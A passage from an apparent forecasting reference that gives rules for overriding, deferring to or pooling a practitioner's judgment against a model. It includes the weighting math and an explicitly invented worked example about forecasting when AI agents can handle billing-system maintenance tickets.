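Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the decision-maker value harms and benefits differently. If the company's managers dislike spending a dollar on the upgrade as much as losing two dollars, the 30% threshold doubles to 60%. Preferences like this belong in the threshold because, when a forecaster raises a probability "to be on the safe side", others can't tell how much of it comes from caution and how much from evidence.

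### Conditions for overriding, deferring and pooling

The rule below is this reference's own synthesis of the evidence on questions, expertise, models and track records. Nobody has tested it as a whole. An analyst can override or defer only if every condition in the relevant column is met.

| What to check | Override the practitioner if | Defer to the practitioner if |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Both sides have answered the same question. | Both sides have answered the same question. |
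| Private facts | The practitioner has no specific fact that the model lacks. | The practitioner has such a fact, and it would move the forecast a lot. |
| The model | It has beaten a naive baseline on this kind of question. | It hasn't, or nobody has checked. |
| The claim | Experience can't teach it, as with an obstacle that will "take ten years". | The practitioner has judged many similar cases and quickly learned the results. |

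In every other case, the analyst should pool the two forecasts. Each forecast's weight stays between 0.25 and 0.75 when a track record is the only reason to prefer one side. An override also requires the other reasons in the table.

The rule applies to individual claims. If an engineer says "the new model fixed 20 of the 50 bugs I gave it, but AI won't fix the other 30 before 2035", the analyst can defer to the engineer on the first claim and may be able to override the second.

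Few of the real disputes meet all four conditions for an override. Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" for computer Go comes closest, because it was a long-range impression and a measured trend pointed to an earlier date. The Anthropic staff's 4x figure from April 2026 fails the first condition, because nobody outside the company knew exactly what the staff had been asked. Demis Hassabis probably did have private facts about DeepMind's work on the Millennium Prize Problems, but nobody had practice in predicting when AI would solve one, so pooling the forecasts was right. Mayland in effect did that by giving 40%.

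### Should anyone ever override?

Some evidence suggests that a practitioner's weight should never be zero. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* compared simple models, managers, and a combination of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination did best in all five, explaining about 16% more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone. The paper also assessed giving each side half the weight, which requires no track record.

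It is also very hard to show that a practitioner has no information beyond the model's. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test that takes cases that look the same to the model and checks whether people's predictions are still related to the outcomes. If they are, the people may have information the model lacks. The test needs many cases with known outcomes, which a loan office has and a forecaster of AI progress doesn't.

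Giving the practitioner's judgment a small weight can capture information the forecaster missed, with little loss of accuracy if there is none. Suppose the practitioner's typical error is three times the forecaster's and their errors are independent. The best weight on the practitioner is then 10%, which lowers the average squared error by 10% compared with using the forecaster alone.

But pooling also brings in the practitioner's bias. If a practitioner's probabilities are typically 20 points too high, giving them a weight of 0.25 adds five points to every forecast. Unlike random errors, this bias doesn't cancel out over many forecasts. An analyst who knew its exact size could subtract it before pooling, but analysts rarely know it, as the two conflicting ways of discounting the staff's 4x showed.

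This argument is weaker when the weight is small. In the example with a 10% weight, pooling still improves accuracy unless the practitioner's bias is more than about three times the forecaster's typical error.

Shared errors are a better reason to override. If the two people's errors are correlated, the best weight on the practitioner falls, and it reaches zero when:

correlation of errors = forecaster's typical error ÷ practitioner's typical error

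When the practitioner's errors are three times as large as the model's, a correlation of one third between their errors is enough that giving the practitioner any positive weight makes the forecast worse. Two people who both rely on METR's charts could easily reach that correlation. The practitioner is then repeating, less accurately, evidence the model already uses, which is why one condition for overriding is that the practitioner has no private facts. If an analyst isn't sure whether the practitioner has any, a weight of 0.1 in a plain average is a reasonable compromise and will seldom lead to a different decision from a full override.

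### An invented dispute, from first claim to final number

A company has 60 engineers maintaining an old billing system. In December 2026 a forecaster tells the company's managers that AI agents will be doing the maintenance by spring. The lead engineer says it won't happen for ten years.

They agree to forecast whether the best available agent will fix at least 60% of 50 randomly chosen maintenance tickets, without help, by the end of December 2027. Each ticket takes an engineer two to four hours, and two engineers who don't know who did the work will judge the results. The engineer's earlier estimate of ten years was for replacing the whole team, including the people who deal with customers. On this narrower question, the engineer gives 20% and the forecaster 80%.

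The forecaster started from OpenAI's figures, where agents' success rate on tasks of this length rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. The month before, the engineer had tried an agent on 50 of the company's own tickets, and it fixed 15, or 30%. The forecaster's model lacked this result, so the forecaster adds it. If the log odds of success keep rising as fast as they did at OpenAI, 30% becomes 60% in a little over eight months, around August 2027. Allowing for slower progress on old code, the forecaster now gives 60%.

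The engineer stays at 20% because the billing system depends on rules that nobody has written down. Those missing rules explain some of last month's failures, but the engineer has no experience of how fast agents overcome such problems.

The managers pool the two forecasts because the conditions for an override and for deference aren't met. The forecaster and the engineer are answering the same question, and the model now includes the engineer's private fact. But an override isn't justified, because nobody has tested the forecaster's growth curve on this company's tickets. Deference isn't justified either, because the engineer's remaining claim is about the next year.

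The forecaster and the engineer had answered the same 12 yes-or-no questions about AI benchmarks during 2026. The product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened was 30 times the engineer's. The managers judge that the questions had a correlation of about 0.3, so the 12 count as 2.8 independent questions, and a in the shrinking rule is 0.23. They set r at 1/2 because benchmarks are a different measure from billing tickets. The odds shrink from 30 to about 1.5, which gives the forecaster 60% of the weight and the engineer 40%.

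**The number.** The log-odds average is 42%. Both sides have now seen the same ticket results, so the managers don't extremize.

To use agents safely, the company would need a new testing system, which costs $2 million. Not having it when agents are ready would cost $8 million in lost savings, so buying it is worthwhile if the chance that agents will be ready is above 25%. The combined forecast is 42%, so the company should buy the system. The engineer's weight would have to exceed 84% to reverse that decision, so the managers didn't need to choose the weights so carefully.

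Then the supplier doubles the price to $4 million, which raises the threshold for buying to 50%. The weights now affect the decision, because the forecaster's 60% alone would justify buying but the pooled 42% doesn't. The conditions for an override aren't met, so the company waits and plans another test for late March.

The March test could change the weights. The forecaster's curve predicts that the agent will fix 42% of the tickets, and the engineer predicts 33%. If the agent fixes 21 of 50, that result is 2.4 times as likely under the forecaster's prediction as under the engineer's, assuming the tickets are independent. The odds in the forecaster's favor would rise from 1.5 to about 3.6, which implies a weight of 78%, but the limit on weights caps it at 75%. With the December probabilities, the pooled forecast would then be 49%, just short of the threshold, though the forecaster and the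 engineer should both give new probabilities after seeing the result. If the agent fixes only 16, the engineer gets about two thirds of the weight.

One test of 50 tickets can't show much, because chance alone moves the result by about seven percentage points either way. If the curve beat both "no change" and the engineer's predictions in several tests, it would pass the baseline check, and the managers could consider an override on later questions of the same kind.

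A new model could also settle the matter early. If one comes out in May and the engineer finds that it fixes 35 of 50 tickets, the managers should go by that result, whatever the forecaster's curve predicted for May.
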